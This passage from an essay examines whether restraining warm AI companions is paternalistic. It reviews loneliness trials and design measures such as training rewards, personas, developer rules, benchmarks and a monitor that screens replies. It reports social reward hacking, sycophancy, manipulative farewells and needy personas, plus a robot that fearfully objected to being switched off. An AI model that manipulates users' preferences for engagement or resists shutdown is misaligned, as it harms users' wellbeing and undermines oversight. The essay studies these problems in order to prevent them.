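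Someone can accept these arguments and still support a ban on chatbots making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The objection is to measures that affect every user in order to protect a minority whom developers cannot identify in advance, such as making all assistants less warm or barring adults from companion apps. Only some of these measures are paternalistic, although critics generally describe them that way.

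### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because it believes the person will be better off. A company that removes romantic role-play to avoid lawsuits limits what its users can do, but it is not acting paternalistically, because it is not trying to benefit them.

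Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him because we don't speak his language, we may hold him back until we find out whether he knows about the damage. A soft paternalist allows only this and would let him cross if he knows the danger and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks we may sometimes hold him back even then. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) states the soft view more generally, saying that interference is justifiable only when the person did not choose the action "in a substantially voluntary way".

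Much of the argument for prevention requires only the soft view of paternalism. The man with the heating bill never chose a companion, so a developer that makes it less likely that he gradually ends up with one is not overruling his decision. Only the hard view would justify keeping a companion from an adult who understands the risks and wants one anyway.

The encyclopedia also separates mistakes about means from disagreements about ends. Suppose a woman wants to get married and spends every evening with an AI boyfriend because she thinks it is good practice for dating. If the relationship is making her avoid dates, a "weak" paternalist could interfere because her choice defeats her own aim. If she would rather have the AI than a husband, only a "strong" paternalist would interfere, on the ground that she wants the wrong thing. Developers who want assistants to steer users towards human relationships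 do not always make clear which kind of paternalism they have in mind.

Evidence about loneliness cannot settle the matter by itself. Mill thought a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would have turned out better. If making one's own decisions is part of living well, an interference that makes someone less lonely can still leave him worse off overall.

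### What warnings, defaults, opt-ins and bans do to a choice

A default is what users get if they choose nothing, while an opt-in feature stays off until they ask for it. The two overlap, since an assistant that is restrained by default and has a warmer setting offers warmth as an opt-in. The practical difference is how much the developer makes users do to turn the feature on, which could be a single tap or reading a page of explanation and then confirming.

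| Measure | What an adult can still do | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Everything | No, because it only informs |
| Restrained default with a warmer setting | Everything, after changing the setting | Hardly, if the setting is easy to find |
| Opt-in with an explanation | Everything, after a deliberate request | At most softly, because it checks that the choice is informed |
| Restraint that users cannot change | Use another product | Depends on the developer's reason and on the alternatives |
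| Ban covering adults | Nothing lawful | Yes, and hard towards those who understand the risk |

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call warnings and defaults "nudges" because they change how choices are presented without removing any option or adding a significant burden. They describe nudging as a libertarian form of paternalism. By the encyclopedia's definition, most nudging is not paternalism because, like a label on a cigarette packet, it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty.

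Defaults work because people tend to leave them alone, but this is also a drawback. A restrained default would protect the man with the heating bill because he would never open the settings, but a lonely woman who would have preferred a warmer assistant may never learn that she could have one. Critics also object to nudges that people don't notice and would reject if they did. A developer can meet this objection by stating plainly that the assistant keeps some distance, why it does so and how to change it. The default can still work after people are told about it. The encyclopedia cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect.

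A ban on companion apps would be paternalistic even though it would restrict companies rather than users. The encyclopedia gives the comparable case of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. Some users of companion apps have also accepted the risk, while others have not understood it. A ban would apply to both groups, so it would be hard paternalism towards the first and soft paternalism towards the second.

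### Relief after one conversation

How much adults lose through restraint depends on how much a warm AI helps them. The best-known early evidence is a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika. About 3% of them, roughly 30 people, said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. It would matter a great deal if even a few of them were right. But the survey had no comparison group, relied on users' own accounts, and concerned a version of Replika built on a much older language model.

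Experiments give better evidence of short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024; journal version 2026) reports the largest set. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale with either the chatbot or the other person. The small fall with YouTube could have been due to chance, and people who did nothing became about 5 points lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to another person. The human partner was also a stranger recruited online, so the result does not show that chatbots relieve loneliness as well as friends do.

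Another experiment in the series compared chatbot designs by randomly assigning 1,381 people to one of three chatbots built on the same model: a caring companion, a general assistant told to be formal and impersonal, and a limited program that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and did not change detectably with the limited program. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and this difference accounted for much of the companion's larger effect on loneliness.

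This is the clearest evidence that a cold assistant deprives people of comfort. However, the assistant was colder than many proposals for restraint would require. Its instructions ruled out personal interaction, and every message was labelled as AI-generated. A developer could stop an assistant from claiming feelings while still training it to listen closely and respond to what people tell it. If the comfort comes from feeling heard, such an assistant might still provide most of it, but the experiment did not include one.

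### Whether the relief lasts

The same researchers also followed people for a week. The 314 people who completed the chatbot condition talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness fell by about 6 points in an average session. Over the week, however, their loneliness fell at about the same rate as that of 362 people who only answered daily questions about it. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have felt caring. The chatbot group scored about 5 points lower than this control group, but only in ratings made immediately after a chat. The chatbot therefore relieved loneliness each day, but there was little sign that the relief built up.

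Longer trials have mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites one in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks had better emotional and general wellbeing than students who did not receive the app. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial found no effect on loneliness, but people with a chatbot had a stronger desire for social contact after one week and after two. This counts against the fear that an AI quickly reduces the desire for company, though a stronger desire could also mean that people were missing something.

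In Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting with a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing one-sentence journal entries. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that Sam was less effective against loneliness because it didn't need support in return.

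The comparison was not entirely even, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. The study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, also notes that students have many chances to meet people, so companions might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This before-and-after fall is weak evidence, because the control group in the week-long experiment shows that loneliness can also fall without a chatbot.

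The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. It asked some of its 12,365 French adult participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes the sample as representative of the population. People in the AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone, although they rated the conversations as enjoyable. A trial this large can detect effects too small for any one person to notice, so the result does not imply serious harm to most users. Many participants were also assigned conversations they would not have sought, so the trial is better evidence about promoting AI as a remedy for loneliness than about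 what happens when lonely people choose it.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, instead surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months, leaving them to decide how much to use chatbots. More social use of chatbots predicted greater emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the order was reversed, and people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with people.

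There is therefore good evidence of relief after a conversation, but the evidence for lasting improvement is weak, and some findings suggest the opposite. The null result for wellbeing in the British trial fits this pattern. These findings don't rule out lasting benefit for isolated people, since *Self-Expansion Through AI* notes that effects vary widely with age, attachment style and patterns of use.

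Temporary relief from loneliness still has some value, just as a phone call from a relative does even if the person is lonely again a few days later. Defenders of warm assistants can fairly claim that these products offer comfort, but not yet that they treat loneliness. A company that advertises its assistant as a treatment is misinforming the adults whose choices it says it respects.

### Preferences that the AI has shaped

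A deeper problem with appealing to users' choices is that an AI may have helped produce the wishes it satisfies. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a long relationship, people's wants are neither stable nor independent of the AI. The user's goals can change, and so can the way the user judges whether the AI is meeting them. AI alignment usually aims to make systems do what people want, and researchers often simplify this by treating those wants as fixed and unaffected by the AI. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning a system with people's goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other.

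Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well by defeating the purpose of the score, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to make more mess to clean up. In the social version, which can arise without anyone intending it, an AI uses social cues to change what users want or how they see things, earning short-term rewards such as longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of users' long-term wellbeing.

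The man with the heating bill first wanted an answer about a charge. After four months of attentive replies, he wanted someone to listen to him every night. The assistant now does that, but it helped create the desire, so his satisfaction is weak evidence that the relationship is good for him or that he chose it freely.

This argument would go too far if it discounted every preference that a relationship has shaped. A woman whose friend drags her to the opera may come to love it, and to love going with that friend. Nobody thinks the taste isn't really hers or that the friend has wronged her. People come to care about many things this way, and if such preferences didn't count, hardly anyone's choice of friends would deserve respect.

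The objection must therefore be to particular kinds of influence. The friend takes her to the opera because he loves it and thinks she might too, whereas training on ratings favours whatever raises ratings, whether or not it is good for the user. Her tastes may also change his, and she has other friends who prefer football. A developer's training decision can influence a very large number of people in the same direction at once, including some who have nobody to influence them differently. These differences are matters of degree, and we also criticise people, such as flatterers and cult recruiters, who shape what others want for their own ends.

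Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. They suggest helping users to recognise patterns in a relationship that they would not endorse on reflection if they were aware of them. The encyclopedia discusses a similar test for nudges. For the man, the test is whether he would still welcome the assistant's attention if he knew why the company had trained it to be so attentive. He might, since people often like a bartender even though they know he is friendly partly for tips.

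Time away from AI may make such reflection easier. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, some people gave up AI for two weeks and others for one day. Two weeks after their break ended, the first group reported feeling more autonomous and more competent than the second. They also reported using AI less, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. Most participants had used AI for practical tasks, so the finding is only weak evidence about companionship, but it suggests that people's sense of autonomy can change once they step back from a habit.

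The argument also applies to restrained assistants. An assistant that keeps asking the man about his brother is also shaping what he wants, toward a life its developer thinks better. Every setting affects his preferences, so a developer cannot defend a cool manner as neutral. The argument does give companies reason to shift training away from short-term ratings and conversation time, and to be more open about how an assistant is meant to influence people. A fairly warm assistant could meet both demands.

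### Declining to build a product

Developers can answer the charge of paternalism more simply by saying that they interfere with nobody when they choose not to make something. A restaurant that serves no wine does not force its customers to be sober. In the encyclopedia's example, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to another child to spend in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. Users likewise have no obvious claim to warmth that a company never offered them.

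This is a good answer for a small company, or for one product among many, but a weaker one when a few firms supply most of the assistants people use. In the British survey, most people who had turned to AI for company or support had used a general-purpose system. If one large developer makes its assistant more distant, its users can move to a rival. If all the large developers do so, whether by imitation or under political pressure, most people lose the option in practice, though no single company removed it. The companies would then restrict adults much as a regulator would, but with no duty to publish their reasons and hear objections. Restraint may still be right, but a dominant firm owes its users a better justification than "we chose not to build it".

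People could still use companion apps or run a downloaded model themselves, though few lonely people will run their own model. Turning to companion apps could defeat the purpose of restraint, because five of the six apps in the Harvard farewell study produced manipulative replies. A person who finds a general-purpose assistant too cold to talk to may end up with a product that makes leaving harder. A developer considering strict restraint has good reason to measure how often this happens, which no study described here has done.

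The answer is also unavailable to a company that withdraws warmth it has already provided, because its users then lose something they had.

### A content adult and a user who asked for distance

Suppose the contented 78-year-old widower has read a plain account of the risks and knows he isn't talking to a person. A warning doesn't wrong him. He can change a restrained default in a few minutes if somebody shows him the setting. It is reasonable to ask him once to confirm that he wants a warmer manner, but asking every week would be nagging. A ban, or a restraint that no available product let him change, would overrule his voluntary choice, and only hard paternalism could justify that.

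A hard paternalist would need evidence that the man is suffering a serious harm he cannot see. Average results from trials do not provide it, because they are weak evidence about a man who sleeps well and sees his daughter on Sundays. The French trial is a reason to tell him that nightly conversations might leave him lonelier, but not a reason to decide for him.

Autonomy can also be a reason for restraint. The 24-year-old who keeps deleting and reinstalling her companion app, for example, tells a general-purpose assistant while she is calm to keep its distance and never to play her boyfriend, however much she asks. When the assistant later follows this instruction, it acts with her consent, so the second condition for paternalism is not met. An assistant that dropped the instruction as soon as she seemed lonely would treat her earlier decision as worthless.

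The difficulty arises when, at one in the morning, she asks the assistant to forget what she told it on Sunday. Her two requests now conflict. The Sunday request should carry more weight, because it reflects the motive she endorses and she made it for exactly this situation. The encyclopedia describes a similar pension scheme, in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to savings before they receive the money. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and nobody should be bound for ever by an instruction to a chatbot. A sensible compromise would be for the assistant to agree to the change but delay it until the next day. If she still wants it at lunchtime, the developer should respect her decision.

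### A 14-year-old

Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interfere with a competent adult, but for children he put it on those who oppose interference. A developer therefore doesn't need to show that a 14-year-old's choice of AI companion was involuntary before limiting it. Whether a particular limit does more good than harm is still an open question.

The September 2026 study *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords and a language model to find those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. It then analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of these posts and grouped the quotations into 53 topics.

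Adults rarely need some of these benefits from an AI. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Others described painful experiences through fictional scenes because they could not yet describe them directly. A chatbot was available when parents were busy and a professional appointment was weeks away, and users didn't need anyone's permission to talk to it.

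Users described equally specific harms. Some said they gave up sleep, schoolwork and friends, or chatted instead of revising for upcoming exams. One had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. Another knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because this seemed to hurt it. Several reported that characters turned sexual against their wishes, and one character continued after the user said they were underage. One user had trouble remembering whether certain events had happened in real life or in a chat.

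These accounts cannot show whether benefit or harm is more common. The researchers inferred ages from the text and did not verify them. Their keyword scores gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and their instructions for choosing quotations prioritised dependence and difficulty stopping, so the sample is skewed towards problems. The study also cannot show that the chatbots caused the problems users described.

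The accounts are more useful for deciding which limits make sense. Some users supported strict limits on sexual content for people their age but objected to losing emotional and creative uses as well. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Another, afraid of being hacked or identified, left a platform that asked for a face scan to prove their age. A teenager's objection does not have the authority of an informed adult's, but it can still be factually correct. A 14-year-old who loses the only place where he talks about his panic attacks is worse off until something replaces it.

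Soft paternalism therefore supports restricting the 14-year-old's chatbot much more than the widower's. A developer can remove sexual role-play, simulated hurt and pleas to stay from a teenager's version without offering a setting to restore them, because a 14-year-old's consent to them would carry little weight and nothing in the accounts suggests that the benefits depend on them. Justifying a complete ban would also require arguing that the practice, disclosure and comfort are not worth the remaining risk of dependence, or that teenagers will find them elsewhere. That may well be true for a teenager with attentive parents and a good school counsellor, but it is most doubtful for the users who wrote about turning to a chatbot because nobody else was available.

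## Measures that prevent harmful attachment

Developers can try to prevent harmful attachment at several points before it forms. They decide what training will reward, give the model a persona, write rules for its conversations, build a product around it and choose who may open an account. These decisions affect different causes of dependence, and a later one may not correct an earlier one. For example, an age limit does not protect adults from a model that flatters its users.

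### Tracing harms back to traits

Knox and colleagues identify 18 traits of AI companions that could be harmful and that developers might change, and they suggest possible causes and effects of each. The table lists five of the traits.

| Trait | Where it might come from | Harm it might do | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neediness and jealousy | Rewards for engagement; jealous lovers in the training text | The user sees friends less to avoid upsetting the AI | Respond supportively when the user leaves or mentions other people |
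| Seeming to suffer or need protection | Efforts to make a character believable | Guilt, and major decisions made for the AI's sake | Leave out expressions of fear and suffering by default |
| Sycophancy | Training on ratings or engagement | False beliefs go uncorrected | Train the model to disagree gently |
| Unfailing friendliness | A designer's choice | Less patience with ordinary friction between people | Avoid personas that are always warm and never critical |
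| Poor handling of groups | Technical limits | Time with the AI is time away from people | Let several people use the AI together |

Knox and colleagues present every link from cause to trait and from trait to harm as a hypothesis for others to test. They drew the traits from news reports, expert discussion and science fiction, and included those their team found plausibly harmful. A developer can use these hypotheses to decide what to study, but not to tell which trait does the most harm.

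In one experiment, when a small robot called Nao fearfully objected to being switched off, people left it on more often than when it made no objection, and many said they had done so out of compassion. A robot's expressed fear can therefore change what people do in a single encounter, but it is still unknown whether it keeps someone in a relationship for years.

### What training rewards

After a language model has learnt to predict text, developers have it write many replies, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the score depends on how long people keep talking or how much they like each reply, the model learns to write whatever keeps them talking or pleases them. Knox and colleagues note that the makers of XiaoIce, a popular companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. They also describe an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew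 because it was too eager to please. OpenAI said the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

To fix this, a developer can change the score by leaving out conversation length, marking down replies that agree with the user against the evidence, and rewarding replies that support the user's other relationships. This targets sycophancy, which drew people towards the AI for advice in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Hiring professionals to rate replies would not be enough, since Knox and colleagues cite research in which even carefully collected professional ratings encouraged sycophancy.

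A company that does this alone may lose customers to rivals whose assistants agree more readily. A better score is also slow to collect. To learn whether a way of talking leads to dependence, a developer has to follow people for weeks and then work out which of several hundred replies contributed to it. The developer could instead ask people a week later whether a conversation was worth having, but someone who has become dependent will probably say yes.

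OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company aims to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't see the scores a company uses in training, so they have to judge such a promise by its models' replies.

### The persona

A persona is the character a model presents, including its name, its manner and what it claims about itself. Knox and colleagues recommend a persona that is secure, makes no demands and is pleased to hear about the user's friends. This addresses attachment that grows when users feel that the model is somebody who needs company. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence that such a persona would help, although the trial did not test removing only the persona's apparent needs.

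Some users would object because they choose needy characters on purpose. Character.AI has hosted one called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues compare satisfying such a wish to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but is trying to quit. The comparison suits the student who keeps reinstalling her companion app, but it is less apt for a reader of gothic romances who enjoys an hour with a jealous character and then logs off.

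Their advice against unfailing friendliness is harder to apply. They suggest that a companion could respond to abuse with a time-out and seem less engaged until the user repairs the relationship. But that would be acting hurt, which is the behaviour they want to remove elsewhere. The companion could set the same limit without acting hurt by saying plainly that the conversation will stop if the insults continue.

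### Rewriting "I missed you"

Suppose the man who first asked about his heating bill spends nine days at his brother's. When he returns, the assistant writes, "I missed you! It's been lonely here without our talks. Where have you been?" The assistant is claiming that his absence caused it pain and asking him to account for his time away, which gives him a reason to feel bad about a good visit with his brother.

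The developer could replace this with "Welcome back. When we last talked, you were nervous about staying with your brother. How did it go?" This still greets him, suggests that what he said earlier mattered, and invites him to talk. It leaves out the loneliness and treats the visit as something to talk about rather than an offence. It is also better than "I am an AI and do not experience absence," which answers a question he didn't ask and is an unkind way to greet anyone.

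If he asks outright whether the assistant missed him, it should answer. It could write, "No, as far as anyone can tell. You never have to worry about leaving me alone. I'd like to hear about the visit, though." Whether a phrase gives him a reason to feel guilty or change his plans is a more useful test than whether it literally claims a wish. Ordinary English is full of phrases like "I'd like", and an assistant that avoided them all would sound stilted.

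Some of Knox and colleagues' sample replies are open to criticism on these grounds. When a user leaves to see other people, they suggest, "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." This asks nothing of the user, but it promises that the AI will still be available, which only the company can ensure. They also suggest, "It gives me calm to know that you're strengthening your other relationships." The aim is good, but this still makes the AI's peace of mind depend on what the user does.

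The rewritten greeting removes pressure, and he may still grow attached to an assistant that remembers his brother.

### What developers' rules ask for

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave in conversation and train the models on them. These rules address dependence that builds up over many individually harmless exchanges, since a model can both avoid encouraging reliance and respond to signs of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules.

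In October 2025 OpenAI made explicit in its Model Spec that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. A year later the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The value most relevant to emotional reliance is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

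Under the new text, the model should consider what a user would want on reflection but must not decide for him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". At one in the morning, an assistant following this guidance could remind the man that he had hoped to get more sleep, but it could not refuse to talk because it had concluded that he really wanted to sleep.

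In the January 2026 version of the constitution for its AI model, Claude, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. We return to such friends because they do us good, not because we feel compelled to.

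Neither company forbids emotional support, and both appeal to what the user would think on reflection. Their guidance differs more in form. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. He also thinks OpenAI made a mistake when its revision removed guidance on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which the company treated as matters of style. Outsiders can check whether a model's replies follow a rule more easily than whether it has good character, but a model with good character may handle a case that no rule covers.

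OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also arranges its rules in a hierarchy. Nobody can override a root-level rule, but users can override a user-level default by asking, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. Mowshowitz reports that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged. This respects adults' choices, but it is awkward for the student who asked an assistant on Sunday never to play her boyfriend. Read literally, the rules let her replace that instruction with a new request at one in the morning. The newer guidance on reflection would at least allow the assistant to remind her of what she asked on Sunday before it complies.

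Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Emotional reliance involves many difficult cases. For example, encouraging someone to see friends is good advice if they have friends, but it may be painful if they have none.

### Whether models follow such rules

When OpenAI published the 2025 Spec, it acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. That month the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trained ChatGPT to notice when someone was treating it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. That figure covers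 several kinds of sensitive conversation, including those about psychosis and suicide, and it is a relative reduction, so it does not show how many poor replies remained.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built INTIMA, a public test of companionship behaviour in general-purpose models. They searched a Reddit community about ChatGPT for posts that mentioned companions, chose 53 detailed personal accounts, and used them to list user behaviours such as naming the AI, preferring it to people or confessing loneliness. Three language models then wrote 368 test prompts illustrating 31 of these behaviours.

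The researchers collected one reply to each prompt from Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Another model, Qwen-3, scored each reply for four traits that reinforce companionship and four that maintain boundaries. The companionship traits were agreeing too readily, seeming human, prolonging the conversation, and presenting the AI as better than people. The boundary traits were suggesting human contact, admitting professional limits, admitting its limits as a program, and declining to act as a person.

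All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. When a user said that the AI was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Claude also thanked the user, but it encouraged them to look after their human relationships too. The rarest reinforcing trait was presenting the AI as better than people.

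Claude was the most likely to decline a human role when users expressed love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 were the least likely to maintain boundaries when users described loneliness, grief or poor mental health. The other commercial model, o3-mini, maintained boundaries more often with these vulnerable users. Kaffee and colleagues are most concerned that boundaries weakened when users seemed most in need of them.

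How worrying this is depends on what the scores mean. To a user with anxiety and depression, Claude wrote that it was "completely okay to not be okay right now", while Phi-4 mentioned a mental health professional. Phi-4's reply looks safer in the scoring, but nobody measured which reply helped. A follow-up question can also count as prolonging the conversation, so the rewritten greeting to the man back from his brother's might lose marks for asking how the visit went. A developer that trained its model to do well on this test could end up with an assistant that is distant with people in distress. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current assistants behave.

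INTIMA's prompts are single messages, whereas attachment develops over many conversations. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier conversation affects how models respond. They had a language model play users who revealed more or less about themselves over several turns, from small talk to feeling "like a fraud waiting to be exposed". They compared how four models responded to equally personal messages after different conversation histories, using the criteria from INTIMA and two related benchmarks. They ran 126 conversations per model for each pattern of disclosure.

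The model could respond differently to equally deep disclosures depending on what came earlier in the conversation, particularly in whether it accepted or challenged the user's view. The difference grew with the total amount of deep disclosure and did not depend on any single confession. Most differences had shrunk but were still detectable several turns after the conversation returned to trivial topics.

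Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in recorded conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the people most consistently when users stepped back from personal subjects, and less so when they opened up. The users were simulated and the conversations short, but the findings are a good reason not to certify an assistant on its answers to single messages. The same model may treat a user's first question about a heating bill quite differently from their hundredth late-night message.

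### Screening replies before the user sees them

Training does not prevent every unsuitable reply, so a developer can add a second model to catch those that remain. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* reports a small test of this approach. The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten, the user formed a one-sided bond with the chatbot; in another ten, the chatbot was merely sycophantic; and the last ten showed neither problem.

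After every message, a version of Claude judged five separate times whether the conversation so far showed such a bond. The researchers compared three rules for how many of the five judgements had to be positive before the system stepped in.

| Positive judgements required | One-sided bonds caught | Sycophantic conversations wrongly blocked | Ordinary conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
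| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The strictest requirement separated the conversations perfectly, usually within the first few exchanges. But there were so few examples that, even for conversations just like these, the system could miss up to about 31% of the bonds and wrongly block up to about 17% of the rest, based on standard 95% confidence intervals.

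Real conversations would probably be harder to judge. The same company's models wrote and judged the test conversations, and a model asked to write about an unhealthy bond is likely to make it obvious. One of the ten was obvious from the opening message, in which the user called the chatbot the only source they still trusted. The man with the heating bill sent nothing like that for months. His case would look more like the sycophantic conversations, which the looser rules often misclassified as bonds.

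The method also used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chatbot, so it would be expensive to run on every conversation. The researchers tested only detection. They proposed stopping the conversation or rephrasing the reply, but tried neither on users. Users might not notice if the chatbot's "I missed you" were rephrased, but cutting someone off just after they have said something intimate could hurt them a good deal.

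### Memory, company and contact

Product features are the easiest things for a developer to remove, but the trials of memory and voice give little reason to remove either. Removing them would inconvenience all users for an uncertain gain. Features that make leaving harder are better candidates for removal. For example, a company can stop a companion from using manipulative farewells or sending anxious messages while its user is offline.

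Knox and colleagues would also design assistants for several people to use together. Most assistants work best with one person at a time, so using them competes with spending time with other people. YouTube has a similar limitation, since it can't recommend videos for a group watching together. One app, Pengu, has two people look after a virtual pet together. Designs like this address the displacement of human company more than attachment to the assistant, and they would do little for someone who uses an assistant to discuss what he can't tell anyone else.

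### Reminders that the AI is not human

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI appeal to both lawmakers and companies because they are cheap to implement and don't remove features or restrict users' choices. New York requires companion chatbots to give one at least every three hours, including a statement that the AI cannot feel human emotion. The reasoning is that people will be less likely to become dependent if they keep in mind that the chatbot cannot return their feelings.

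In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed the idea that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot prevents harmful attachment. They argue that most people who are attached to a chatbot already know what it is. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think reminders could even increase attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because chatbots are not human and will not judge or gossip, and confiding brings people closer. Reminders could also sadden someone whose only comfort is the chatbot and, in the worst case, encourage suicidal thoughts about joining it.

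Their argument has several steps, and the evidence for them varies.

| Step | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a chatbot is artificial does not prevent attachment | Several studies of attached users | Whether those users would be more attached if they thought about it less |
| People confide because it is not human, and confiding increases closeness | Users' accounts; decades of research on disclosure | Whether a reminder makes anyone confide more |
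| Reminders make isolated people sadder | Users describe sadness that their companion is artificial | Whether a reminder causes or worsens it |
| Reminders could encourage suicidal thoughts | A young person's final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot | Whether a reminder played any part |

The first step is well supported and is enough to show that lawmakers should not expect much from reminders. The predictions of harm are plausible but much less certain. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo discussed two teenagers who had died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had written about "shifting" to another reality. She said it was unclear whether their interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and poor mental health led to both the interest and the chatbot use.

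A trial that randomly assigns people to receive reminders or not, and tracks their attachment and mood, would settle the dispute. The loneliness experiment that labelled an assistant's messages as AI-generated cannot settle it, because that assistant was also much colder than the companion.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo still think reminders may be useful in some contexts, and call for research on how to word them and when to pause them. A reminder's effect probably depends largely on what the user believes at the time. A timed notice that appears while someone is describing a bereavement corrects no false belief and interrupts them at a painful moment. But the same fact can relieve a user who feels guilty about going on holiday without the AI. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion tell such a user, "I don't experience distress when offline". To give this reminder when it is needed,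 a developer needs a model that can recognise the user's worry, because a timer cannot.

### Who gets access

Finally, developers decide who can use the product. They can exclude children or give them a restricted version. Knox and colleagues suggest disabling romantic and sexual role-play for minors and making very heavy use less convenient. These measures address the user's vulnerability, which no change to the persona can remove. They work best if they are in place before someone joins, because an age limit introduced later also ends the relationships of children already using the product.

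The case for age limits rests more on children's limited capacity to consent than on evidence that the limits reduce dependence. They also depend on companies applying them properly. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Meta's internal rules once allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. When xAI added a sexually explicit companion to its Grok app, the iPhone version reportedly still carried a rating for ages 12 and up.

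Stricter age checks also have drawbacks. A system that estimates age from a face or from chats will sometimes mistake adults for children, and some people will leave rather than hand over an identity document.

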